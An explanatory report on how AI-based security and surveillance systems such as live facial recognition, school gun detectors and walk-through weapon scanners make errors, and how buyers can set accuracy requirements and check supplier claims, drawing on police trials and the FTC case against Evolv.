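# How AI used for security and surveillance fails, and how to test it before use

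## How automated security systems work and how their errors are counted

Automated security systems are computer programs that search images, sound or network data for signs of a threat and notify a person when they find one. Police forces use them to pick out wanted people in a crowd, schools use them to look for guns in camera video, and companies use them to catch attacks on their computer networks. Most current systems use machine learning. Developers train a model on many examples of faces, guns or attacks, and the trained model then scores each new input by how closely it resembles what the system is looking for. If the score is high enough, the system sends an alert.

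An automated security system can miss a real threat or raise a false alert over something harmless. Gun detection software from the American supplier Omnilert has done both, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. In January 2025, a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville and killed another student, and the software connected to the school's cameras did not detect the handgun. In October 2025, Omnilert's software mistook a bag of Doritos for a weapon, and police converged on a 16-year-old. Validating a system means finding out how often it will make each error in the place where it will run, before anyone depends on it.

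### The main types of system

Live face matching compares the faces of passers-by on live video with a watchlist of photographs of people the police want to find. In Britain the camera usually sits on a police van or a lamppost, and at least 13 forces had used the technique by December 2025, according to the government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). Face search on stored images starts from a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or a mobile phone, and returns a ranked list of the most similar faces in a large database such as police custody photographs. A trained operator reviews the list, and an investigating officer makes further checks.

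Gun detection software scans video from cameras that a school or business already owns, looking for firearms in plain view. CBS News' *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns* describes a Colorado school district where the software covers only outdoor areas such as car parks and athletic fields. Walk-through scanners search for concealed weapons. Visitors pass between two upright sensors, and a screen marks where on the body something suspicious appears. A photograph in Igbonoba's *AI in School Security* (2025) shows one such scanner, the Evolv Express, flagging a weapon on a demonstrator's hip. Some concealed-weapon sensors work at a greater distance, such as one from the Canadian company Patriot One that combined machine learning with microwave radar (Fortune, 2019).

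Behaviour analysis looks for actions. For example, the Maryland firm VOLT AI sells schools software that flags fights and medical emergencies as well as firearms. Crowd analysis estimates how dense a crowd is and which way it is moving, and flags departures from the usual pattern. Gunshot detection uses microphones at several known locations, and software works out the gun's position from small differences in when the sound reaches each one. These systems can react only after somebody has fired, as an executive of ZeroEyes, which sells camera-based gun detection, stressed in KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*.

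Network intrusion detectors read records of the traffic between computers, and malware (malicious software) detectors read files and running programs. Both look for either signs of known attacks or activity that differs from normal.

### From camera to police officer

Live face matching includes every processing step, and the other systems follow the same pattern with different components. Suppose a man wanted by the courts walks past a police camera on a shopping street.

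The software can compare faces only within what police call the zone of recognition, where a face is sharp and large enough. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, this zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, so the man may appear on the video without the software comparing his face. Glare, rain, a hat or a glance downwards can also cause a miss. Omnilert blamed the sensor link for the miss at Antioch. Its chief executive, Dave Fraser, told NBC News that the gun was not visible from where the cameras were. That may well be true, but it does not help a school that bought the system to catch a gunman. A test that includes only guns in clear view leaves out such misses, so its results will be better than the school's.

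If the camera does capture the man's face, the model converts it into a template, a mathematical representation of its features, and compares this with a template for each photograph on the watchlist. A poor reference photograph can spoil the comparison. In its *Watchlist* guidance, the College of Policing asks forces to consider whether an old image will still produce an alert if the person has aged. Weapon detection models typically fail by mistaking one object for another. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania, one of several schools that had agreed to help train a detector from CurvePoint, switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

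The comparison produces a score, but different products use different scales. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, reports results for thresholds from 35 to 70. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tests a stored-image search product from Cognitec, uses thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold that suits one product is therefore no guide to the right threshold for another. Nor is a score a probability, so 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person.

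In British policing, the force chooses that threshold. A threshold that works on sharp pictures may fail on blurred ones, because image quality can shift the scores of both true matches and strangers.

When the man's score passes the threshold, the system sends officers an alert showing his face from the video beside the watchlist photograph. A correct alert can still come too late. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) therefore includes recognition time, the delay between a person passing the camera and the alert, which should be short enough for officers to respond before the person has gone too far. There can also be too many alerts for the available staff. Essex Police's policy on live face matching (2026) warns that too large a watchlist could require a prohibitive number of people to respond.

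A reviewer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the man. Reviewers also make errors, which need to be tested separately. The response can still go wrong after a reviewer has caught the mistake. In the Doritos case, four teenagers were waiting for a lift home from football practice, as Simpson reports in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026). School officials looked at the footage, recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes, according to the Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police*, a post on a blog about AI governance. Police still came, and the students' lawsuit alleges that at least six patrol cars arrived and that some officers had their guns drawn. An official inspector later found that the school's process for delegating authority had failed and that a principal had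 apparently never been trained on the tool.

### Counting correct alerts and errors

Suppose now that 10,000 people walk past the camera and that 20 of them are on the watchlist. The counts below are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On the watchlist | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not on the watchlist | 10 | 9,970 | 9,980 |
| Total | 28 | 9,972 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that raise a correct alert, which in this crowd is 18 of 20, or 90%. Face recognition testers call it the true positive identification rate (TPIR). The false alert rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alert, here 10 of 9,980, or about 0.1%. Face recognition testers call it the false positive identification rate (FPIR). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 18 of 28, or 64%. The base rate is the share of all inputs that are real targets, here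 20 of 10,000, or 0.2%.

On this street, the false alert rate is 0.1%, but more than a third of the alerts are wrong, and that proportion would grow if fewer wanted people walked by. People easily confuse the false alert rate with precision and take 0.1% to mean that one alert in a thousand is wrong.

Published false alert rates also differ in what they divide by. The College of Policing divides false alerts by everyone who passes the camera, while the National Physical Laboratory leaves out people on the watchlist. This hardly changes the result because so few of the people passing are on the watchlist. Dividing by video frames instead of days of camera use can make the rate look far lower. In 2019 the gun detection company Athena told Fortune that a new installation might produce two or three false alerts per camera per day. If the software examines ten frames a second (an assumed figure),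 each camera produces 864,000 frames a day, and the rate is about one false alert in every 290,000 to 430,000 frames. A school with 100 cameras would still have 200 to 300 false alerts a day to check.

Testers must also decide what counts as a target. Igbonoba reported that a school district in Texas received alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard's rifle. A supplier could argue that the toy gun alert was correct because the object is shaped like a gun, while the school would call it a false alarm.

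Figures taken at different stages of the process are not comparable either. ZeroEyes told KTNV that it had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far in 2026 and that more than 160 of them led to police apprehensions. The resulting rate of roughly 4% does not measure the software's precision. ZeroEyes staff review the images before notifying anyone, so the 4,000 alerts do not show how often the software alone was wrong. Police may also apprehend someone who has no gun, or fail to apprehend someone who has one.

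The 2 is the hardest number in the table to obtain. False alerts are usually discovered when someone looks at the pictures or stops the wrong person, but a wanted person who walks past unnoticed leaves no record. The College of Policing therefore tells forces that they can measure the detection rate only by putting known people, such as police staff, on a special watchlist and sending them through the crowd. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that 353,000 faces were scanned without a false match. Even if that is accurate, a force could get the same record by setting a very high threshold that let many wanted people through.

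### Why a single accuracy figure says little

Accuracy usually means the share of all inputs that a system handles correctly. For the invented street, that is 18 plus 9,970 out of 10,000, or 99.88%. Software that never raised an alert would score 99.8%. Software that found only 10 of the 20 wanted people but raised no false alerts would score 99.9%, beating the system that found 18. These scores are high mainly because thousands of people who are not wanted pass without an alert, so accuracy barely reflects the missed people and false alerts that a buyer wants to know about.

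Guns on camera are even rarer. According to a supplier profile on Intel's website, ZeroEyes analyses more than three billion images a day. At that volume, an accuracy of 99.9999% would still mean at least 3,000 errors a day.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise says on its *IREX 10* page about iris recognition tests that no single number can fully describe a biometric system's accuracy, because there are two kinds of error and an operator can reduce one by allowing more of the other. NIST has also stopped using the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, because that threshold is typically far from any that people would use in practice.

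### Moving the threshold

The Corsight test shows how much detection falls when a higher match threshold is used to reduce false alerts. In 2022, 401 volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras during five live deployments in London and Cardiff. The National Physical Laboratory later used Corsight's software to compare the saved video with a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran the video first with the volunteers' pictures added to the watchlist, to count detections, and then without them, to count false alerts. This is a recorded-data test, which uses stored material for which the testers know the correct answers. At a threshold of 45, the software detected 93.8% of the volunteers' passes and raised 48 false alerts. At 55, it detected 89.3% and raised seven. At 63, it raised none, but the detection rate fell by another six percentage points.

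These counts are a poor guide to the balance between missed people and false alerts on a real street, because the same volunteers served both as wanted people and as strangers, in equal numbers. At the same rates, raising the threshold from 45 to 55 for the invented crowd of 10,000 would miss about one more of the 20 wanted people and spare roughly 100 others a false alert. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whom the police are looking for and what happens to the people they stop.

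The length of the watchlist also matters, because a passer-by is more likely to resemble a stranger on a longer list. The laboratory writes the false alert rate as FPIR(*N*, *T*), where *N* is the number of images on the watchlist and *T* is the threshold. When the false alert rate is small, the laboratory treats it as proportional to *N* and treats the detection rate as almost unaffected by *N*. A false alert rate of 0.17% with 180,000 images thus becomes 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800, though the laboratory calculated these two smaller rates and did not observe them. A buyer can't compare suppliers' false alert rates without knowing the *N* and *T* behind each one.

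In stored-image search, the operator can choose not to use a threshold. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software without a threshold on good-quality photographs, the right person came first in 99.91% of 3,513 searches. With a threshold of 0.9, the figure fell to 91.9%, but searches for people who were not in the database returned nobody. Without a threshold, those searches return a list of look-alikes, and the reviewer has to reject them all.

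### Robustness and rigour

Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions differ from those of training and testing, or when someone tries to defeat the system. Even modest changes in conditions can affect performance. In the Corsight test, the detection rate at the same threshold of 55 ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus, although every day of filming was bright and sunny. Part of the gap may reflect the daily mix of volunteers, which also varied.

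A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. The laboratory in this test, for example, used reference photographs taken on the same day as the volunteers' walks, while a police watchlist can contain custody pictures that are years old. The detection rate in a real deployment could be lower for that reason alone.

Rigour is how well the evidence supports the claim made about a system. It is a property of the test and the argument, so a system can be rigorously tested without being robust, or robust without having been rigorously tested. The organisers of the filming asked volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, and the National Physical Laboratory explained that it was studying the faces that the system processed, not people who avoid the lens. The evidence suits that limited claim,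 and the test would be no less rigorous if the software turned out to be unreliable on a wet November evening.

Good software can also have worthless evidence behind it. Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, said that it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false alert rates even across demographic groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out, as Biometric Update reported, that the figure came from tests of a different algorithm, made by NEC and used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. A threshold from NEC's scale could not show that Corsight's software treated people evenly. That required a test of the Corsight software itself, which the laboratory published in March 2026.

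## Deciding how accurate a system must be

A buyer needs to decide in advance what share of alerts must be correct, how many targets the system may miss and how many alerts staff can check. Asking only for "an accurate system" gives the buyer no grounds for rejecting a bad one. Each requirement limits the others, and the rarer the targets are, the harder it is to meet all three.

### Calculating precision

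Precision follows from the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false alert rate *f*. If *n* people pass a camera, *nb* of them are on the watchlist, and *nbd* of those set off a correct alert. The other *n*(1 − *b*) people set off *n*(1 − *b*)*f* false alerts. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts removes *n*:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The National Physical Laboratory's figures for Corsight at threshold 55 with 18,000 images were 89% detection and one false alert per 5,700 people. If 10,000 people walked down a street and five of them were wanted, a system with those rates would, on average, find 4.45 of the five and raise 1.75 false alerts, so about 72% of its alerts would be correct. If the false alert rate were 1 in 1,000 instead, it would raise ten false alerts, and about 31% of its alerts would be correct.

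Better detection would barely raise precision. If the software found all five wanted people, precision at a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise only from 31% to 33%, because the false alerts come from the 9,995 other people. Worse detection would lower precision more. In a University of Cambridge trial of the system in Essex, the software identified only about half of the people on the watchlist, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. With *d* at 0.5, the 72% precision falls to 59% and the 31% precision falls to 20%.

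A buyer can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the precision *p* that the staff need:

*f* = *bd*(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *b*))

On the same street, half of the alerts will be correct if the false alert rate is about 1 in 2,200. For nine in ten to be correct, the rate has to be about 1 in 20,000.

All of this depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, which nobody knows exactly. The table applies the formula to three crowds of 10,000, with a detection rate of 89%. The laboratory estimated the rate of 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800 images.

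| Wanted people in the crowd | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 5,700 | Precision at 1 in 57,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8% | 34% | 84% |
| 5 | 31% | 72% | 96% |
| 50 | 82% | 96% | 99.6% |

Dividing the number of correct alerts in past deployments by the detection rate, and then by the number of faces scanned, gives a rough estimate of the base rate. Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* for Essex Police (2026) lists 350 correct alerts among 2,586,230 faces over 76 deployments. That implies about 1.5 wanted people per 10,000 faces if the software found 89% of them, or about 2.7 if it found only half. Five in 10,000 is therefore a high estimate for Essex, and a force that planned on it would get lower precision than it expected.

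### Axelsson's argument about rare attacks

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), still the usual starting point, applies this reasoning to security software. It begins with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

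He then imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users that writes a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alert rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alerts to be correct. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false alert rate, 58% of its alerts would be correct.

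Axelsson also considered a detector that examines records in groups of ten and raises a false alert on one group in 1,000. That makes 100 false alerts a day. One security officer might have time to check every alert, but at most two a day would be real intrusions, so about 2% of the alerts would be correct. Axelsson expected the officer to stop paying attention well before accuracy fell that low. He had no experiments on security staff to support this and relied on research into the control of power stations, paper mills and other plants. He judged that most operators in those plants would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

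He concluded that false alerts limit an intrusion detector more than missed attacks do, and that a buyer should compare the number of false alerts with the number of attacks expected. The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on a network he invented, whose probabilities he acknowledged were subjective. The reasoning holds for any rare target, including guns in schools.

The absence of an alert is as uninformative as a high accuracy figure. On Axelsson's network, even if the detector missed every attack, 99.998% of the records it did not flag would be harmless.

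A system with low precision can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alert is costly but that ignoring alerts defeats the purpose of having a detector. It proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. If a check takes seconds and a miss could lead to deaths, a buyer may reasonably accept many false alerts for each real one, but staff must still check every alert properly, even the thousandth.

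### The 1-in-1,000 ceiling

For live face matching in England and Wales, the College of Policing advises that the false alert rate should be 0.1% (1 in 1,000) or less "in most scenarios". It bases this figure on operational experience and leaves the senior officer responsible for deciding how many false alerts are acceptable for the force's own use.

The ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 faces is very loose, so a supplier that promises to stay under it has promised very little. Jennings listed four false alerts from the 2,586,230 faces Essex Police scanned. At exactly the ceiling rate, the system would have raised nearly 2,600 false alerts alongside its 350 correct ones, and only about 12% of its alerts would have been correct.

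A short trial with no false alerts can show that a system meets its target, but it gives only a rough idea of the true error rate. The Home Office used the 0.1% ceiling on false alerts as its target when it tested live face matching at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that the cameras saw about 7,500 faces and raised no false alerts. A system with a false alert rate of 0.1% would probably have raised seven or eight, so this one almost certainly beat the target. But even if its true rate were 1 in 2,500, about one in 20 trials of this size would end without a false alert.

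The number of false alerts also depends on the size of the crowd, which a single percentage does not show. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that 38,000 people passed the cameras during eight hours in Oxford Street on one of the filming days, and 7,000 during four and a half hours in Cardiff. At a rate of one false alert per 1,000 people, officers in Oxford Street would have had one about every 13 minutes and officers in Cardiff about every 39 minutes.

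### What the error rate divides by

Police in Western Australia ended a five-month trial of live face matching on 31 October 2026. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final figures of 1,380,882 faces, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts. The force reports the errors as 0.00065%, which is their share of all faces. Their share of alerts is 3.1%.

| Nine incorrect alerts divided by | Result | What it measures |
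|---|---:|---|
| 1,380,882 faces | 0.00065%, or 1 in 153,000 | The chance that one scan produces a false alert |
| 292 alerts | 3.1%, or 1 in 32 | The chance that an alert is wrong |
| 100 deployments | 0.09 per deployment | How often officers will deal with a false alert |

All three results are correct, but 3.1% is the one an officer needs when approaching a suspect. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, urges police to report errors as a share of both scans and alerts, along with the interventions that follow. The 1.38 million faces are also not a count of separate people, because the same person can pass a camera many times.

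Percentages based on so few errors can change quickly. After three months the force had reported 905,117 faces and 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, according to Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. The errors amounted to 0.0009% of faces and 3.8% of alerts. Only one of the next 83 alerts (1.2%) was wrong, and the drop may be only luck.

The base rate varied too. At the Perth Royal Show the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts, or one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 elsewhere. If strangers set off false alerts equally often in both settings, about one alert in ten at the show would have been wrong, against one in 37 elsewhere. A force that measures precision in a city centre should expect lower precision at a family event.

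The force says it chose a conservative threshold to minimise incorrect alerts, but it gives no detection rate. Its 283 correct alerts could cover nearly everyone on the list who passed by, or only a small fraction.

### From rates to daily workload

An alert rate that seems low for one camera can add up to a steady stream of alerts across a large site. *Safer Schools* (2023), a post on Conduit Street, a blog about Maryland county government, reported that Baltimore County's public schools were adding 1,000 cameras, for a total of 7,000 on 180 campuses. Omnilert's gun detection software would monitor them, and the school system had chosen to have the company review the alerts.

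One false alert per camera per year is a low rate, but across 7,000 cameras it adds up to about 19 a day. If one real gun came into view of the cameras each year and the software detected it, about one alert in 7,000 would be correct. Each camera would have to average about 135 years between false alerts for the whole system to raise only one a week.

In 2019, Athena described two or three false alerts per camera per day. At that rate, the same district would get 14,000 to 21,000 a day. If each took a minute to check, the work would fill 29 to 44 eight-hour shifts a day. No district could staff that, so a buyer can reject such a system before testing whether it finds guns.

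A buyer should also ask how alerts are distributed through the day, and set a limit for the busiest hour as well as for the whole day. A central team can easily handle nineteen alerts spread evenly through the day. But if half of them arrive while pupils are carrying umbrellas and sports equipment through the gates, an alert about a real gun could wait in a queue.

### Weighing misses against false alerts

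To decide whether a lower threshold is worthwhile, a buyer can calculate how many extra false alerts it brings for each extra target found. If detection rises by Δ*d* and the false alert rate by Δ*f*, the answer is:

extra false alerts per extra target = (1 − *b*)Δ*f* / (*b*Δ*d*)

The lower threshold is better if one miss does more harm than that many false alerts.

Essex Police considered lowering its threshold after the laboratory had tested its software. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition*, Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need to find more people, and against going above 55 because the police might miss dangerous offenders. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would raise detection by 1.7 percentage points, but he thought this was not necessarily worth a rise of 0.23 points in false alerts, and the force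 stayed at 55.

Essex Police did not say which watchlist size the 0.23-point rise in the false alert rate assumed, but only one of the three sizes the National Physical Laboratory tested fits. With 180,000 images, the laboratory measured a false alert rate of 0.17% at threshold 55 and 0.52% at threshold 50, so a rise of 0.23 points at threshold 51 is plausible. With 18,000 images, the rate was only about 0.05% even at threshold 50, which is too low for a rise of that size.

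The watchlists in Essex are far smaller. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports 1,322 identities across all the watchlists from 38 deployments. If the 0.23-point figure scales with watchlist size, it falls to 0.0023 points for a list of 1,800 images, while the gain in detection stays at about 1.7 points.

The next table shows the effect of lowering the threshold on the street with 10,000 passers-by and five wanted people. In each row, the lower threshold finds an extra 0.085 wanted people on average, or about one more every 12 days if a crowd like this passes daily. The author calculated the ratios.

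| Images on the watchlist | Rise in false alert rate (percentage points) | Extra false alerts per 10,000 people | Extra false alerts per extra person found |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 180,000 | 0.23 | 23 | 270 |
| 18,000 | 0.023 | 2.3 | 27 |
| 1,800 | 0.0023 | 0.23 | 2.7 |

Few people would accept 270 false alerts to find one more wanted person, but many would accept three, at least if the person was dangerous and officers only asked those wrongly flagged a few questions. The choice looks very different once the false alert rate is the one for the watchlist that the force uses.

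At the lower base rate estimated for Essex, about 1.5 wanted people in 10,000, the number of added false alerts per extra wanted person found rises to about nine for an 1,800-image list. The force's own record suggests a lower ratio. At the laboratory's rate of 1 in 57,000, the 2,586,230 faces the force scanned should have produced about 45 false alerts, but Jennings listed four. The laboratory found that the false alert rate roughly doubles for each 3.5-point drop in the threshold, so a threshold of 51 might have produced about nine false alerts instead of four. It might also have found about seven more wanted people, which is roughly one extra false alert for each extra person found. However, four errors are too few to support a firm estimate, and nobody measured how many more people a lower threshold would find on the streets of Essex.

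Essex Police may still have been right to keep the threshold at 55, for example because a lower one could spread false alerts less evenly between groups of people. But the increase of 0.23 points is a poor reason for keeping it there, since that figure applies to a watchlist about 100 times longer than the force needed.

The comparison also depends on whose harm counts. The National Physical Laboratory, which was assessing fairness to the people scanned, treated false alerts as the greater concern. Taylor objected to a higher threshold because it would expose the public to offenders whom the police fail to find. Both concerns are legitimate, and a buyer has to decide openly which matters more because that can't be determined by testing accuracy.

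How people respond to an alert matters as much as the alert itself. In Western Australia, officers spoke to all nine people whom the system wrongly flagged and arrested none, according to the police commissioner's account in UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*. The students in the Doritos case faced a much more dangerous response to a single false alert. A police force can reduce the harm from false alerts by changing how officers approach people, and may then be able to use a lower threshold.

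The right threshold can also differ between targets. Essex Police's (2026) procedure for live face matching allows the authorising officer to lower the threshold if the intelligence case supports it and the officer records the reasons in full. Searching for a missing child at risk of harm could justify many more false alerts than searching for a man who missed a court hearing over a minor theft.

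### Writing the requirement

A written requirement turns these decisions into limits that testers can check. The Essex procedure has several of the necessary parts. It adopts the 1-in-1,000 false alert rate, requires the authorising officer to specify a minimum threshold, and ties each deployment to a date, time, place and duration. The watchlist must serve a defined policing purpose. The procedure also covers the reference pictures. After the force blamed three false alerts on poor images, it set the software to reject any face smaller than 100 pixels.

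The requirements must include a minimum detection rate as well as the false alert limit, and the system must meet both at the same threshold and with the same watchlist. Otherwise a supplier could report the detection rate at a low threshold and the false alert rate at a high one. The two examples below use invented limits.

| | Face matching on a shopping street | Gun detection in a school district |
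|---|---|---|
| Target | Adults wanted by the courts, on a list of up to 1,800 images | Any handgun or long gun in plain view, including realistic replicas |
| Place | One street in daylight, with 10,000 passers-by a day | 7,000 cameras, indoors and outdoors, during school hours |
| Detection rate | At least 85% of passes by known volunteers | At least 90% of staged walks with a visible gun |
| False alert rate | At most 1 in 20,000 passers-by | At most one per camera per year |
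| Alerts per day | About five, if five wanted people pass | About 19 |
| Harm from a miss | A wanted person remains free and may hurt someone | An attacker gets further before anyone raises the alarm |
| Harm from a false alert | Officers stop and question a stranger | Armed police may confront a pupil |

On the shopping street, these limits would make about nine in ten alerts correct. If only two wanted people passed each day, that share would fall to 77%, so the requirement should state the assumed daily number of wanted people and require a new calculation if that number turns out to be wrong.

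A buyer should also check that a trial of practical length could reveal a system that fails. If 60,000 passers-by, or six days' traffic on this street, set off no false alerts, the buyer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 20,000. For a limit of 1 in 57,000, the same confidence would require 171,000 passers-by with no false alerts, which would take more than 17 days. Both calculations treat each pass as independent, but the same person's face can set off repeated false alerts. In the laboratory's test, three volunteers accounted for all seven false alerts at threshold 55, so a trial needs many different people as well as many passes.

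## Checking what a supplier's accuracy claim rests on

A buyer who has set limits for misses and false alerts can check a supplier's claims against them, but many claims are too vague to check. In a sales flyer for its Express walk-through scanner, Evolv (2026) promises "high confidence threat detection" and says the scanner consistently tells weapons from everyday items such as phones and keys. A footnote cites the company's own tests and outside tests it commissioned as support. Those tests may be sound, but neither the claim nor the footnote gives a detection rate or a false alert rate.

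Six questions reveal what a claim like this rests on. Their order matters because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary. For example, if the test used a different product, the size of the test doesn't matter.

1. Which product did the testers use, and which version of it?
2. Which threshold or sensitivity setting did they use, and do both error rates come from that setting?
3. Which data did they use: what weapons or faces, what harmless objects, and what kind of place?
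4. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could change the report?
5. How many targets and how many non-targets did the test include, and how many of each did the system get wrong?
6. What did the test leave out?

### The product and its settings

A test result applies to the version tested. AI weapon scanners need regular software updates, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, and an update can change both error rates. In 2023 Evolv also introduced a more sensitive setting, meant to catch more knives, so a test from 2022 doesn't show how the scanner performs on that setting.

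A test result for one company's product doesn't show how well another company's will work. Essex Police relied on such a result when it took a 0.6 threshold from tests of NEC's algorithm. Each developer's model calculates similarity in its own way, so no general formula converts one product's scores into another's. To find equivalent settings, a tester has to run both products on the same pictures and adjust the thresholds until the false alert rates match. Even then, the products may differ in their detection rates and in how their errors are spread across groups of people.

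Someone who read 0.6 as 60 on Corsight's scale would have chosen a stricter setting than the 55 the force later kept, and the software would probably have missed more wanted people.

The sensitivity setting matters just as much for weapon scanners. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, sued Evolv. It alleged that the company had falsely claimed its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, summarised the complaint as alleging that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity settings, and that its false positive rate rose to as much as 50% at higher settings. If that is right, Evolv's claims about detecting weapons and ignoring harmless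 items may each have been roughly true at some setting, but never both at the same setting.

The FTC's main example was an October 2022 attack in which a student carried a seven-inch knife past a school's Express scanners and stabbed a classmate. Undark identifies the school as a high school in Utica, New York. School officials then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The district later replaced the scanners with ordinary metal detectors.

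Neither the FTC's announcement nor Ferguson's statement explains what the 50% is a share of. It could be the share of harmless pupils who set off the scanner, in which case staff at a school of 1,000 would have about 500 people to check every morning. It could also be the share of alarms that were false, which would be unusually good for a weapon detector. The figure probably refers to pupils, since Ferguson treats it as cancelling much of the scanner's advantage over metal detectors, but buyers should be told which it is.

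Customers choose different sensitivity settings for the same weapons scanner. The National Museum of the Marine Corps in Virginia uses maximum sensitivity and gets frequent false alarms from umbrellas, phones and glasses cases, according to Army Times' *VA hospitals pay for AI weapons scanners testers say are error prone* (2025). Nikita Ermolaev, an engineer at the security research firm IPVM, told the paper that a hospital short of guards could choose a lower setting to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more weapons. A buyer therefore needs the rates of both false alarms and missed weapons at the setting its staff can cope with.

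Evolv settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC*, it said it was "pleased that the FTC did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The FTC did allege that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, but because the case was settled, no court ruled on how well they work.

### The objects in the test

A test should use the weapons and the harmless objects that people will carry at the buyer's site. Evolv's flyer mentions phones and keys. The FTC's complaint names laptops, binders and water bottles, which many pupils bring to school. In Bristol, Tennessee, ring binders set off the scanners, and pupils now put them on a table with their laptops and phone chargers before they walk through. A scanner could do well in a test with sports fans who carry only phones and keys, and still stop a large share of pupils at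 a school.

A single detection rate for "weapons" can also hide a failure on one kind of weapon. Suppose testers carry 90 guns and 10 knives through a scanner, and it finds every gun and no knives. Its detection rate is 90%, yet it would be useless against a knife attack like the one in Utica. Undark reports that researchers find knives harder to detect than guns, and that schools frequently confiscate knives. Detection can also depend on what a weapon is made of. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the complaint as alleging that the Express detects only metallic objects. A buyer should ask for a separate result for each type of weapon it wants to keep out.

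### Who ran the test

Evolv advertised that a "fully independent third party" had validated its Express scanner. The tester was the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. According to Ferguson, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored luncheons at its conferences. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, based on more than 1,000 pages of documents, reports that Evolv also paid for the testing and that neither side disclosed this. The public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3, but a private version IPVM obtained recorded several failures.

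A supplier's control over a test report is a bigger problem than its paying for the test, which does not by itself make the results wrong. A buyer should ask who chose the weapons and the pass mark, who could edit the text, and whether the tester was free to publish a bad result. The buyer should also read the full report, because averages like 2.84 can hide failures.

Getting the full report can be difficult. Evolv told Army Times that it shares outside test results with prospective customers, but declined to give the paper a copy. Its competitor Xtract One, which won a contract worth up to $1.3 million at a veterans' hospital in Chicago, said nondisclosure agreements prevented it from releasing other organisations' tests. A buyer, unlike a journalist, can refuse to sign a contract until it has seen the results.

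The court order in the Evolv case contains a standard that buyers could copy into their contracts. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms or test results only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. The evidence must also support the claim when considered with all other relevant and reliable evidence, so Evolv cannot rely on one good result and ignore several bad ones.

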